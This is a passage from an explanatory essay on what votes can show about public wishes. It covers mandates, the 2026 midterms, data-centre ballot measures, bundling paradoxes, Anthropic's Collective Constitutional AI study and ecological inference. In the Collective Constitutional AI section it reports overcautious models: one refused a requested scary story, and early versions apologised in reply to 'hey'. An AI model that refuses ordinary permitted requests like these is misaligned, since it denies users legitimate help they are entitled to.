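Dahl accepted that division and used it to argue against people who claim mandates. The 1940 presidential election was the first that researchers analysed systematically with surveys, so no earlier president could have supported a claim with the evidence available at the time. Surveys did not help much afterwards either, because the analysis came too late. Winners normally announce their mandates within days, but the study of the 1940 election first appeared in 1944. Dahl allowed that a well-founded claim was possible in principle, but it would require a complex analysis that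 might give the winner little support.

Fast polling has weakened the objection about timing, since researchers can now publish voters' stated reasons on election night. A harder problem is that people may adopt a policy because their candidate supports it. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz used repeated interviews with the same people and found that voters often pick a politician first and adopt that politician's views later. A survey after the election would show these people agreeing with the winner's policy, and researchers could easily mistake that agreement for the reason they voted for the winner. Interviewing the same people before the campaign would help show which came first.

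### Mandates as politicians' inferences

Some political scientists study what politicians believe about an election rather than what voters meant. *Presidential Mandates* (Conley, 2001) treats a mandate as an inference politicians draw from the result. In this account, presidents claim a mandate only when they can mobilise voters and Congress behind a major change. Their decision depends on the margin of victory, how particular groups voted and who sits in Congress. Using data on elections since 1828, Conley showed that these conditions predict fairly accurately which presidents ask for major policy changes at the start of their term.

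Conley classifies the 1964 and 1980 presidential elections as popular mandates, while Dahl says neither gave the president a mandate. They can both be right, because Conley is explaining when a president can successfully claim a mandate and Dahl is judging whether the claim is true.

In *Comparing Competing Theories on the Causes of Mandate Perceptions*, Grossback, Peterson and Stimson (2005) tested what makes members of Congress act as if there were a mandate. They compared Conley's account, which centres on the president, with their own, in which members respond to signs that public opinion has moved. The test covered the 20 national elections from 1960 to 1998.

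They classed votes in Congress as liberal or conservative and calculated each member's usual share of liberal votes in the year after an election. After every ten votes, they compared the member's record so far with that usual share. If the record differed by more than one standard deviation in the direction of the winning side, they counted the member as reacting to a mandate. For example, a Republican who voted unusually liberally for the first few months after a Democratic victory and then drifted back would count.

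On average, 130 of the 535 members of Congress reacted, with a low of 47 after the 1996 election and a high of 257 after those of 1980 and 1982. Other things being equal, a change of control in a chamber added about 19 members to the number who reacted, and a gain of 45 more seats added about 36. Fewer members reacted after bigger presidential victories, the opposite of what Conley's account predicts. National results still affected members when changes in their own margins were held constant. Legislators seem to react when a result suggests that voters have changed their minds, and a popular president's re-election doesn't suggest that.

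The exact sizes of the effects are uncertain because the full model estimates nine of them from 20 elections. The measure also matches the usual idea of a mandate only loosely. Grossback and colleagues had treated the 1964 election as a mandate in earlier work, but it produced 78 reactions, well below average.

The main finding nevertheless suggests that many members of the Congress elected in 2026 may vote as if the public had moved, as many members have after similar results. Both chambers changed hands, and Democrats flipped at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts, according to the Associated Press count in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). But Grossback and colleagues accept that the public support members think they see may be illusory, and they measured movement along a single scale from liberal to conservative.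 Their study gives no reason to think that the voters of 2026 moved on AI in particular.

### Models in which the margin is a message

Economists have built models in which voters send a message about policy through the size of the win. Ronny Razin published one in *Signaling and Election Motivations in a Voting Model with Common Values and Responsive Candidates* (2003), and Joseph McMurray published another in *Voting as Communicating* (2017). In both, everybody wants the best policy, and each voter has a little private information about what it is. The winner looks at the vote share before choosing a policy, so a large win leads to a bolder policy than a narrow win does.

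A single vote almost never decides who wins a large election, but every vote changes the margin slightly, so voters in these models have a reason to think about the message as well as the winner. These aims can conflict. Someone who wants a candidate to win but fears the candidate will go too far has a reason to vote for the opponent, and Razin showed that elections can then pool voters' knowledge poorly. In McMurray's model, poorly informed people may stay home to avoid distorting the message.

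A much simpler example shows how strong such a message could be. Suppose that strict rules for AI companies are either good or bad overall, with even odds at the start. Each voter independently has a 51 per cent chance of being right, and everyone votes on this question alone. If the side in favour leads by *m* votes, the odds that strict rules are good become

$$\left(\frac{0.51}{0.49}\right)^{m}$$

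to one. A lead of 20 votes gives odds of about 2 to 1, and a lead of 100 votes gives about 55 to 1. Millions of barely informed voters could settle the matter beyond reasonable doubt.

They could do so only if the voters want the same thing and differ only in what they know. A landowner hoping to sell a field for a data centre and a neighbour dreading the noise have different interests, and a vote on the data centre shows only which side has more people. The voters' errors must also be independent, as in Page and Shapiro's argument about polls, but a single misleading advertisement can lead many voters to make the same error.

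In a congressional election, the hardest assumption to defend is that everyone understands the margin to be about the same subject. Suppose 10 per cent of people vote on AI and 90 per cent on prices. If the Democratic share among the AI voters rises from 40 to 60 per cent, the party's total rises by two points. A rise of 2.2 points among the price voters has almost the same effect. The winner can't tell from the two extra points which of these happened.

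### What drove votes for Congress in 2026

Surveys of the kind Kelley recommended suggest that prices are the better guess. According to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about 4 in 10 voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country, and about 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy. That leaves roughly 3 in 10 for all other issues combined, including AI. ABC News' *Voter frustration about the economy went beyond gas prices, Voter Poll shows* (2026) reported that about three-quarters of voters in the same survey described the economy as either not good or poor. Associated Press' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026) concluded that inflation had caused Republicans' losses.

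That conclusion is also an inference, because an issue can matter to the country without changing anyone's vote. But pollsters had also asked people more directly what they wanted, and in a survey published in October, voters said the next Congress should focus on costs and Iran, according to Associated Press' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (2026). Newton also acknowledged that exit polls showed anger about petrol and grocery prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption, and described the government's support for big technology companies as another source of discontent.

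In Brent Buchanan's poll, AI drove only one per cent of votes, but *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a poll in which 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The figures probably differ because Buchanan's respondents had to pick one main reason, while those in the second poll could rate each factor separately. The same voter could choose prices as the main reason and also call AI a major factor. In the second poll, more people chose other factors, including corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war.

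Neither figure shows in which direction AI influenced people's votes. Someone who hoped a data centre would bring jobs could truthfully call it a major factor.

One per cent of voters can also be enough to decide a close race. If one voter in a hundred switches from the Republican to the Democrat because of AI, the margin changes by two points. That could change who wins, even though the other 99 per cent voted mainly for other reasons. So even good evidence that AI as an issue decided a race wouldn't establish a mandate. Conversely, a policy that everybody wants may not decide any race if both candidates promise it.

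Newton offers two races as evidence. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott after campaigning for an immediate moratorium on new data centres. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted, whom Brown had called "the face of data centers". But in the discussion that Mills reported, Mamo pointed out that Abbott had become more sceptical of data centres as the election approached, as had Josh Shapiro, who was re-elected governor of Pennsylvania. Mamo took both shifts as a sign of growing public resistance. That may be right, but Abbott lost and Shapiro won after similar shifts. It would be more informative to compare Hinojosa's share of the vote with that of other Texas Democrats who said little about data centres. If their share rose just as much, her call for a moratorium probably mattered little.

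The record of campaign groups is weak evidence for a similar reason. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that Tomorrow Together, a political committee that backs candidates who support regulating AI and data centres, won all six races it spent money on. A committee can do that by choosing likely winners. If six candidates each have an 85 per cent chance of winning without the committee's money, all six will win 38 per cent of the time.

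### The local votes on data centres

The local ballot measures are much better evidence, because each one put a specific proposal to voters. Bonatesta counted the results of 3 November for Ballotpedia, a website that tracks American elections. Voters approved 27 of the 28 measures to limit data centres or express opposition to them. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments. Voters also rejected all 13 measures to help data centres or express support for them.

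Data centres lost both in the measures where a yes vote favoured them and in those where a no vote did. If uncertain voters tend to approve whatever is on the ballot, or to reject it, that can't explain both losses, because either habit would have helped data centres in one of the two groups.

Other counts differ slightly, mostly because people count different things. Hashim wrote on the morning after the election that more than 30 restrictions had passed. Ballotpedia's 40 results against data centres combine 27 approvals with 13 rejections. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists five places in Ohio that approved outright bans, while Bonatesta lists three. Ballotpedia classes a ban with narrow exceptions as partial, which probably explains the difference. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) covers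 the whole year up to 13 November and counts 46 of 47 results against data centres.

The measures varied widely. Seventeen of those approved were full or partial bans, and three were six-month moratoriums. Nine of the 40 results came from non-binding measures, including all seven in Illinois. Ohio had 21 of the contests, so Ohio and Illinois together had about two-thirds of them. Four were rezoning proposals in a single town, Wilmington, Ohio, which makes it hard to treat them as four independent readings of public opinion.

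Forty wins out of 41 may also make opinion look more lopsided than it is, because a measure that passes by 52 to 48 counts the same as one that passes by 80 to 20. If every contest had split 52 to 48, nearly half of the voters would have been on the losing side.

The towns are also not a random sample, because a measure tends to reach the ballot where somebody has proposed a data centre and somebody else objects. In Clarksville, Arkansas, residents collected 425 signatures to force each of two votes scheduled for 1 December, and the ban on the ballot in Mandan, North Dakota, on 15 December is a response to a planned facility. Surveys suggest that opposition is common beyond such places but far from universal. A Bowling Green State University poll that Trapnell cites found 71 per cent of Ohioans in favour of a temporary ban on new data centres. In the national Annenberg survey, 49 per cent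 opposed new data centres in their area.

People can vote even clearly against a data centre without opposing AI. Residents worry about electricity and water use, noise and the loss of land, and they might object to an aluminium smelter for the same reasons. Some measures also apply to other developments, such as the one in Grove City, Ohio, which now requires voters to approve any development above certain limits, such as 50 acres or 20 megawatts. Voters in Perry, Ohio, chose to require financial guarantees from developers of very large data centres who want certain tax incentives, which someone who welcomed data centres could also support. The Clarksville measures concern bonds of up to $50 billion and $5 billion, and McCauley notes that they don't directly decide whether the data centre is built.

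AI itself seems to play some part in the opposition. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, argued that wider anxieties about AI affect how people see data centres. Participants in Buchanan's focus groups called data centres "soulless", and some seemed to wonder whether the buildings would expand surveillance. Comparing these votes with votes on warehouses or factories that use similar amounts of land and power would help to show how much AI adds to the opposition.

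Persily also saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas among the places that voted for restrictions. If Republican areas also want to restrict data centres, the number of congressional seats Democrats win is a poor measure of how many people want restrictions.

### What the results of November 2026 justify

The local measures and the congressional result support different conclusions, and several popular claims about AI follow from neither.

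| Conclusion | Local ballot measures | Congressional result |
|---|---|---|
| Most people who voted in a given town preferred its restriction to going without it | Yes | No |
| Opponents of data centres usually win local votes where the issue reaches the ballot | Yes | No |
| Most Americans oppose data centres in their area | No | No |
| Democrats have the legal authority to lead both chambers of Congress | No | Yes |
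| Voters were unhappy about prices | No | Only together with surveys |
| Voters want Congress to rein in AI companies | No | No |
| The public wants chatbots to alert parents about self-harm | No | No |

A "no" in the table means that the election result doesn't establish the conclusion, which may still be true. Most Americans probably do want binding rules for AI companies. The AI Policy Institute found majorities for mandatory safety standards under eight different wordings, and Buchanan's respondents, when choosing industries for Democrats to crack down on, put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Trahan could therefore cite polls to support the claim that voters want rules for AI, and the polls would have supported it equally well if Democrats had lost. There is much less evidence that voters elected Democrats in order to get those rules. Winning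 did give Democrats the authority to propose such rules and try to pass them, and on Dahl's view they don't need a mandate to do that.

A mandate to "rein in" AI companies would also give Congress little to act on. Kelley's version of the theory requires a message specific enough to direct the government, and Newton warned that there is no agreement on what "safe" AI means. Voters who are angry about electricity bills, worried about losing their jobs or afraid of a catastrophe could all support a crackdown but disagree about what the bill should say. Mamo met voters who felt that the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control, but who weren't angry about any specific thing AI was doing.

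Claims about a chatbot's behaviour are even weaker. California's governor signed the parental-alert law in September. A legislator who voted for it and won re-election in November could say that voters had approved the alerts, much as Jackson's supporters could say that voters had approved the bank veto. Jackson's supporters had a better case because the bank was the main issue of that campaign. The legislator would need evidence that voters knew about the alerts, wanted them and chose a candidate partly for that reason. A survey could ask about all three, ideally before telling respondents that the law exists.

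## Inferring views on the parts from a vote on the whole

Even voters who chose a legislator because of California's chatbot law may have wanted its time limits but not its parental alerts. Chatbots and the constitutions written for them are bundles too. Subscribers get everything a chatbot does, whether or not they want it, and people who approve a constitution approve dozens of principles at once.

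### How a bundle can win when every part loses

A bundle can win a vote even if most voters reject each part of it. The political scientists Douglas Rae and Hans Daudt published an example in 1976 and called it Ostrogorski's paradox. According to Drutman's *The Paradoxical Reason Republicans Win Elections Despite Unpopular Policies*, they named it after Moisei Ostrogorski, who wrote a pessimistic study of mass political parties in 1902.

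Suppose five users choose between two assistants, L and R. R alerts a parent when a teenager mentions self-harm, gives political opinions on request and remembers earlier conversations. L does none of these. The table shows which assistant each user prefers on each behaviour.

| User | Parental alerts | Political opinions | Memory | Chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | L | R | R | R |
| Ben | R | L | R | R |
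| Carla | R | R | L | R |
| Dev | L | L | L | L |
| Eli | L | L | L | L |
| Majority | L, 3–2 | L, 3–2 | L, 3–2 | R, 3–2 |

Ana, Ben and Carla each agree with R on two of the three behaviours, so they choose R, and R wins. But only two of the five users want parental alerts, only two want political opinions, and only two want memory. R's maker could truthfully report that most users prefer R, but not that most want parental alerts.

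The example assumes that users care equally about all three behaviours. If they don't, the mismatch can be larger. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each agree with R on only one behaviour, a different one for each, but care about it so much that they choose R anyway. L's version of every behaviour now has a 4–1 majority, but R still wins 3–2. Drutman describes this as a way for intense minorities to rule over a majority.

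R's maker might instead let users vote on each behaviour separately. With the preferences in the table, L's version wins all three votes. But Ana, Ben and Carla each lose two of the three, so most users lose most of the votes. This is called Anscombe's paradox, after the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) notes that a majority may be less happy with the result than if every decision had gone the other way.

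Neither procedure is obviously better here. Each of the five users has one wish per behaviour, which makes 15 in all. L satisfies nine, three each for Dev and Eli and one each for the others. R satisfies only six, but they are two each for Ana, Ben and Carla. Voting on behaviours therefore satisfies more wishes in total, while voting on assistants suits more of the users. A developer who says that the users have decided should say whether they voted on behaviours or on assistants.

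### How often this happens

According to *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023), Anscombe's paradox can't occur if the winning side averages at least three-quarters of the voters across all the issues. This is because more than half of the voters can lose on more than half of the issues only if more than a quarter of all the individual votes are on the losing side. In the table, the winning side averages only 60 per cent.

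The rule doesn't account for how much people care about each vote. In the version with 4–1 majorities, the winning side averages 80 per cent and nobody loses more than one vote, but Ana, Ben and Carla each lose the only vote they care much about.

Mathematical models suggest that the extreme form of Ostrogorski's paradox, in which the winning bundle loses on every issue, is rare. Gehrlein and Merlin (2021), in *On the Probability of the Ostrogorski Paradox*, found that its probability stays below two per cent with three issues and a large electorate, and is almost zero with four issues. They conclude that nobody is likely to see it in a real vote of any size.

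That is reassuring about the paradox but much less so about claims based on bundles. The models describe how opinions might be distributed, and they can't account for a company or a party that deliberately puts an unpopular item in a popular package. More importantly, the claim that the public wants parental alerts is wrong if the alerts are unpopular, even if the rest of the law is popular. Suppose 80 per cent of voters like the time limits, 75 per cent like the safety plans and 40 per cent like the alerts. The law could easily win a referendum, and the result wouldn't be an example of the paradox.

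Drutman looked for milder effects of bundling in American survey data on abortion, healthcare, immigration and the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. The Democratic position was more popular on each issue. About 27 per cent of the electorate agreed with Democrats on all four, and 15 per cent with Republicans. But when Drutman counted whole bundles of positions, the Democratic advantage was only 54 to 46.

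Voters also seemed to weigh the issues unequally. Among people who agreed with Democrats on three issues out of four, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 54 per cent to 21. Among those who agreed with Republicans on three out of four, Trump led by 70 to 4. Drutman infers that people put more weight on the issues where they side with Republicans. He may be right, but these voters could also have been thinking about inflation or something else that the four questions left out. Either way, nobody could have worked out the public's view of abortion from the presidential race.

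### When the parts add up to something nobody chose

The opposite inference, from votes on the parts to approval of the whole, can also fail. Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour showed in *The paradox of multiple elections* (1998) that when people vote on several proposals separately, the winning combination can be the one the fewest people voted for.

Voting on each part separately can produce a whole that nobody voted for, even with only three voters. Suppose they are deciding what an assistant should include in its reply to a teenager who mentions self-harm. It could ask what happened, suggest ways to calm down, or list local services. Each voter wants two of these, and each leaves out a different one. Every item then passes 2–1, so the reply includes all three. If each voter left one out because they thought a frightened teenager wouldn't read a longer reply, the vote produces a result that all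 three wanted to avoid.

Brams and colleagues found real examples in data from about 1.8 million Los Angeles County ballots cast in November 1990, when Californians voted on 28 statewide propositions. None of those voters chose the combination that won in the county, which is not very surprising because 28 yes-or-no questions have 268 million possible combinations of answers. Three related propositions on environmental bonds make a better example. The county's voters approved two and rejected the other, a combination that fewer than 6 per cent of voters had chosen. About a quarter voted yes to all three, and another quarter voted no to all three.

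In 1993 the US House of Representatives passed both President Bill Clinton's budget and the North American Free Trade Agreement, but only 18 per cent of members voted for both. The passage of both measures therefore does not show that most members supported Clinton's economic programme as a whole.

The researchers picked these cases to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how common it is. Brams and colleagues also compared presidential results with Senate and House results from 1976 to 1992. In eight of the ten comparisons the winning combination was also the most common one, and in the other two it came second. But they had to treat each state or district as a single voter, which probably hid many people who split their votes between the parties.

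A combination with few direct supporters can still be a good choice. Brams and colleagues proved that voting item by item picks the combination that agrees with the most individual votes, which is why L won all three votes in the example with five users. That combination is a reasonable compromise for people who care equally about each item and whose view of one item doesn't depend on the others.

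Views about an assistant often depend on each other. A parent might want alerts only if the assistant first tells the teenager that it will send one. Someone else might accept a long memory in an assistant that keeps secrets but object to it in one that reports to parents. Economists call preferences separable when a person's view of each item stays the same whatever happens with the rest. When preferences aren't separable, a question about one item has no definite answer, and respondents have to guess what the rest of the assistant will be like. Grandi (2014), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, cites examples in which the combination chosen by voting on each item separately would lose a direct vote against every other combination. The overlong reply would be such a combination if all three voters liked it least.

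### Majority judgments that contradict each other

Something similar can happen with people's reasons. Suppose three reviewers must decide whether the assistant should alert a teenager's parent in a particular case, and they agree that it should only if the teenager is in danger and telling the parent would help.

| Reviewer | The teenager is in danger | Telling a parent would help | Alert a parent |
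|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | No | Yes | No |
| Third | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer is consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for an alert and rejects the alert itself. A developer could therefore say they had followed the majority if they polled the reviewers on the reasons, worked out the policy from the answers and sent the alert, or if they polled them on the policy directly and didn't send it.

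Legal scholars had noticed this pattern in courts with several judges. Christian List and Philip Pettit then showed, in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), that replacing majority rule with another voting threshold or formula doesn't solve the problem in general. Their theorem, which is related to Kenneth Arrow's theorem about rankings, covers any rule that accepts every consistent set of judgments, treats people equally, and decides every statement in the same way, using only people's judgments of that statement. Any such rule will sometimes produce collective judgments that are inconsistent or incomplete. Avoiding this means dropping at least one of these conditions, for example by letting the votes on the reasons decide the policy.

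Grandi showed that, with an odd number of voters, majority decisions always respect a requirement that every voter's own votes respect, provided the requirement breaks down into conditions that each link no more than two items. Suppose all voters agree that the assistant mustn't both promise secrecy and alert a parent, and vote accordingly. Any two majorities share at least one voter, so the promise and the alert could both win only if someone had voted for both, and nobody did. Three majorities needn't have a voter in common, which is how the overlong reply got through.

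Real cases of contradictory majorities are hard to count because pollsters seldom ask the same people about both a policy and each of the reasons for it.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project built a set of rules for a chatbot from individual statements that the public had voted on. *Collective Constitutional AI* describes how 1,002 American adults visited a website that asked what the rules should be. They could agree with, disagree with or pass on other people's statements and, after 30 votes, add their own. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements. The sample matched the US population on age, gender, income and region, but the organisers accepted only people who had recently both read about generative AI and discussed it.

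Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators cut the list to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything that a constitution couldn't achieve. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because new principles wouldn't give the model any means of reporting it. They would probably have removed a proposal that the assistant alert parents for the same reason, so its absence from the final document isn't evidence of how popular it was.

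The researchers then used the voting records to sort participants into two groups with different opinions. For each statement, they multiplied the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other that agreed. A statement with 90 per cent support in one group and 80 per cent in the other would score 0.72, just below the eventual cut-off of 0.723. This method favours statements that both groups like. It excluded a statement that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare.

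The researchers chose the cut-off for a reason unrelated to public opinion. They wanted the new constitution to contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as the one Anthropic had written for its Claude models, because they thought training was more likely to work with a document of similar length.

Next, they merged overlapping statements and reworded each result as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that". For example, they combined three statements about kindness, two of which also mentioned other virtues, into one principle favouring responses that are kind, honest, objective and helpful. No participant voted on that principle. If 85 per cent agreed with a statement about being kind and helpful, and 85 per cent with one about being kind and objective, as few as 70 per cent may have agreed with both.

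Merging also changed how much each idea counted. The researchers turned ten statements that participants submitted about objectivity and bias into four principles. They didn't want an idea to gain influence just because several people had typed it without seeing each other's versions. In an earlier account of the project, also called *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic said that keeping the duplicates might have preserved majority opinion better and that it was unsure whether it had made the right choice.

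The finished constitution had 75 principles. Anscombe's paradox is very unlikely here, because every statement that passed the cut-off had the support of at least 72 per cent of each group, and most must have had more. But probably very few people agreed with the whole document. If 95 per cent of people accepted each principle and their objections to different principles were unrelated, only about 2 per cent would accept all 75. The true share is probably higher, because the same people tend to object to several principles, but nobody measured it.

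### What the model did differently

Anthropic trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's own constitution, keeping everything else the same. About half of the concepts in the two documents overlapped. The public constitution put more emphasis on impartiality and on people with disabilities, and it more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

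The two models did about equally well on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability, though Anthropic called the difference small. People who compared the models' responses found them similarly helpful but rated Anthropic's model slightly more harmless. That margin was equivalent to winning 53 per cent of comparisons and was barely statistically significant.

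The models' replies differed more visibly. When a researcher asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model declined to take a view. The researchers wrote such prompts to bring out differences, so the replies don't show how often the models differed in ordinary use. The study also had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution.

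People can agree with a principle but dislike how a model applies it. For example, the public constitution included a principle to choose the response that is "least scary". When a researcher asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused, and the other model wrote one. People who agreed that an AI shouldn't be scary may have been thinking of threats or of machines taking over, and most of them probably didn't mean that it should refuse to write scary stories.

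Participants also never voted on what the model should do when principles conflict. For example, one principle is to choose the response that least invades privacy, and another is not to let a person come to harm through inaction. Someone could agree with both and still be undecided about how the model should respond to the teenager who asks for secrecy. The researchers left such trade-offs to the model and wrote that in practice they would need much more human input.

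Engineers made other important choices during training. Early versions of both models were so cautious about harm that they answered "hey" with an apology for their previous responses. The team fixed this by giving the harmlessness data less weight, which changed the balance between two things participants had asked for. The team also trained both models on the same prompts, and later called this a likely mistake because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of those prompts. Participants could therefore have voted for a principle that had little effect on the model.

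So the study supports the claim that these Americans broadly agreed with most of the statements behind the constitution. It doesn't show that they approved of the constitution or would have preferred the model trained on it.

### Asking about the bundle and its parts

After a vote on a bundle, pollsters can learn what people think of its parts by asking the same people about the bundle and about each part. For Senate Bill 1119, a pollster could ask whether respondents support the law, whether they support the alerts, and whether they would prefer the law without the alerts. The last question is the most useful because it keeps the rest of the bundle fixed. In the example with five users, R beats L, but Ana, Dev and Eli would vote to remove the alerts from R.

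A developer can run the same test on an assistant by switching behaviours on and off. Three behaviours give eight versions, few enough for people to compare directly. Ten give 1,024, so each participant would see a few versions chosen at random. The developer could then estimate how much each behaviour raises or lowers, on average, the chance that people choose a version. This average can be positive even if most people don't want the behaviour, because a minority wants it strongly, so the developer would still need to ask people directly to find out what most of them want.

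Researchers can test whether views on one item depend on another by asking about the first item under each setting of the second. Suppose 62 per cent of people want alerts if the assistant warns the teenager beforehand, and 38 per cent want them if it doesn't. A poll that leaves out the warning might find an even split, which would be wrong for both kinds of assistant. Equal percentages wouldn't prove that the views are independent, because some people might switch from yes to no while as many switch the other way. Asking each person both questions would reveal these switches.

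The public constitution's 75 principles form 2,775 pairs, before counting larger combinations, so nobody could test them all. But researchers could start with the pairs that clash in real conversations, such as privacy and the prevention of harm, and show participants the replies that result from putting each principle first. They could also hold a final vote between the finished constitution and the one it would replace. A win for the new constitution would show that people preferred it as a whole, and the votes on individual conflicts would help show what they wanted it to do.

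## Inferring what groups and individuals want from totals

A vote on a single behaviour avoids the problem of bundles, but it still produces only a total. If 60 per cent of a chatbot's users approve of parental alerts, that figure doesn't show whether the younger users approve. A common next step is to compare regions, but in 1950 the sociologist William Robinson showed that this kind of comparison can get even the direction of a difference between groups wrong. Approval could be higher in regions with more young users even if young users approve less than older ones.

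### Robinson's correlations

In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), Robinson used 1930 US census data on illiteracy among people aged ten and over. Among people born abroad, 9.9 per cent were illiterate, compared with 3.1 per cent of people born in the United States. The correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was positive, at 0.118 on a scale from −1 to 1. Robinson then correlated each state's percentage of immigrants with its percentage of illiterate residents. This correlation was −0.526, so states with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy, even though immigrants were more likely to be illiterate.

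The usual explanation is that immigrants tended to settle in states where native-born residents were unusually literate. The native-born were the large majority, so each state's illiteracy rate depended mostly on them.

Race and illiteracy had a positive correlation at every level, but its size depended heavily on the areas Robinson compared.

| Correlation with illiteracy | Individuals | States | Nine census divisions |
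|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign birth | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |

In 2011 Manfred te Grotenhuis and colleagues found that Robinson had used some of the wrong state data. They corrected the correlation from −0.53 to −0.46, which is still negative.

Robinson also worked out how the correlations are related:

$$r_{\text{areas}}=\frac{r-r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{(1-\eta_X^2)(1-\eta_Y^2)}}{\eta_X\,\eta_Y}$$

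*r* is the correlation across all individuals, and *r*<sub>within</sub> is the average correlation among people who live in the same area. Each η runs from 0 to 1 and measures how strongly a characteristic clusters by area. When clustering is weak, the formula divides by a small number, which magnifies small differences. Suppose both η values are 0.3, and the correlation between being young and approving of alerts is 0.10 across all users. The correlation between areas is then 0.61 if the correlation within areas is 0.05, and −0.41 if the correlation within areas is 0.15.

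Robinson thought that correlations within areas were never larger than the overall correlation. Under this formula, Robinson's own immigration example must be an exception, because a positive *r* can turn negative between areas only if *r*<sub>within</sub> is larger than *r*. Robinson's main conclusion, that correlations between areas can't substitute for correlations between individuals, still holds.

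Researchers later named this mistake the ecological fallacy, where "ecological" refers to areas. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026) illustrates it with George Wallace, the segregationist candidate for US president in 1968. In North Carolina, Wallace did best in counties with more Black residents, so a careless analyst could conclude that Black voters liked him more than white voters did. But in a survey covering the former Confederate states, only 0.3 per cent of Black voters reported voting for him. White voters supported Wallace more strongly where they had more Black neighbours.

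Totals are valid evidence for questions about areas. A government deciding which states need reading classes should look at the states' illiteracy rates, but it would be a fallacy to use the same rates to describe immigrants.

### What a total rules out

Three years after Robinson's paper, Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis pointed out that totals still limit what the figures for each group can be. Suppose a chatbot has 100 users, of whom 30 are under 30 years old and 70 are older, and 60 of the 100 approve of parental alerts. Approval among the young could be anywhere from zero, if all 60 who approve are older, to 100 per cent, if all 30 young users approve along with 30 older ones. The range for older users is narrower. At most 30 approvals can come from the young, so between 30 and 60 of the 70 older users approve, which is 43 to 86 per cent.

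The general formula follows from the fact that the total is a weighted average. Let *x* be the share of users who are young, *T* the overall approval rate, *b* the rate among the young and *w* the rate among the rest. Then

$$T=xb+(1-x)w$$

Solving for *b* and letting *w* take its extreme values, 0 and 1, gives the Duncan–Davis bounds:

$$\max\left(0,\;\frac{T-(1-x)}{x}\right)\;\le\; b\;\le\;\min\left(1,\;\frac{T}{x}\right)$$

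The bounds are much tighter when a total is lopsided. If 90 of the 100 users approve, only ten disapprove. Even if all ten are young, 20 of the 30 young users still approve, so the approval rate among young users is between 67 and 100 per cent.

In *Cross-Level/Ecological Inference*, Tam Cho and Manski (2008) repeat Duncan and Davis's example of employed women in Chicago in 1940. Of 409,853 women, 27,601 were not white, and 33,674 worked in domestic service. Those totals put the share of white women in domestic service between 1.6 and 8.8 per cent, which is precise enough for many purposes. For women who were not white, the range was 0 to 100 per cent. Bounds are usually least informative about small groups, which are often the groups people want to know about.

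Bounds can still support a useful claim. Persily observed that Republican areas voted to restrict data centres much as Democratic ones did, but this doesn't establish whether Republicans themselves voted that way. In a hypothetical town where 65 per cent of voters are Republicans and 70 per cent of all voters back a ban, at least 54 per cent of the Republicans must back it, even if every other voter does too ((0.70 − 0.35) ÷ 0.65). If overall support were 60 per cent, the minimum would be only 38 per cent, and the vote wouldn't show that most Republicans wanted the ban.

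Developers also need to predict how approval will change as their mix of users changes. Suppose the share of young users doubles from 30 to 60 per cent, while approval within each age group stays the same. Overall approval, now at 60 per cent, could then be anywhere from 34 to 77 per cent. Philip Cross and Charles Manski made a similar calculation for the 1996 US presidential election, which the Democrat won with 379 electoral votes, when 270 were needed. They asked what the result would have been if the country had had a later mix of ages and ethnic groups and each group in each state had voted as it did in 1996. With the mix forecast for 2004, the Democrat would have received between 302 and 477 votes. With the mix forecast for 2020, the range was 51 to 538, too wide to show who would have won.

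Approval among the young is not identified here, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind wouldn't determine its value. A company with a perfect count of approvals from a billion users would get the same ranges.

### Goodman's regression

The sociologist and statistician Leo Goodman showed in 1953 what it would take to get a single number. Suppose a developer has totals for two regions of equal size. In region A, 20 per cent of users are young and 50 per cent of all users approve of alerts. In region B, 60 per cent are young and 70 per cent approve. Assume that the young approve at the same rate, *b*, in both regions, and that the rest approve at the same rate, *w*. Then

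$$0.5=0.2b+0.8w \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.7=0.6b+0.4w$$

The share of young users rises by 40 points from A to B, and approval rises by 20, so approval must be 50 points higher among the young than among the rest. Approval is then 90 per cent among the young and 40 per cent among the rest. With many regions, an analyst fits a straight line to approval against the share of young users. The line's values at shares of 100 per cent and zero are the estimates for the young and the rest.

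Inferring groups' approval rates from totals depends on assuming that each group's rate is the same in every region. The table shows three sets of approval rates that each give exactly 50 per cent approval in region A and 70 per cent in region B.

| | Young in A | Rest in A | Young in B | Rest in B | All young | All the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rates in both regions | 90% | 40% | 90% | 40% | 90% | 40% |
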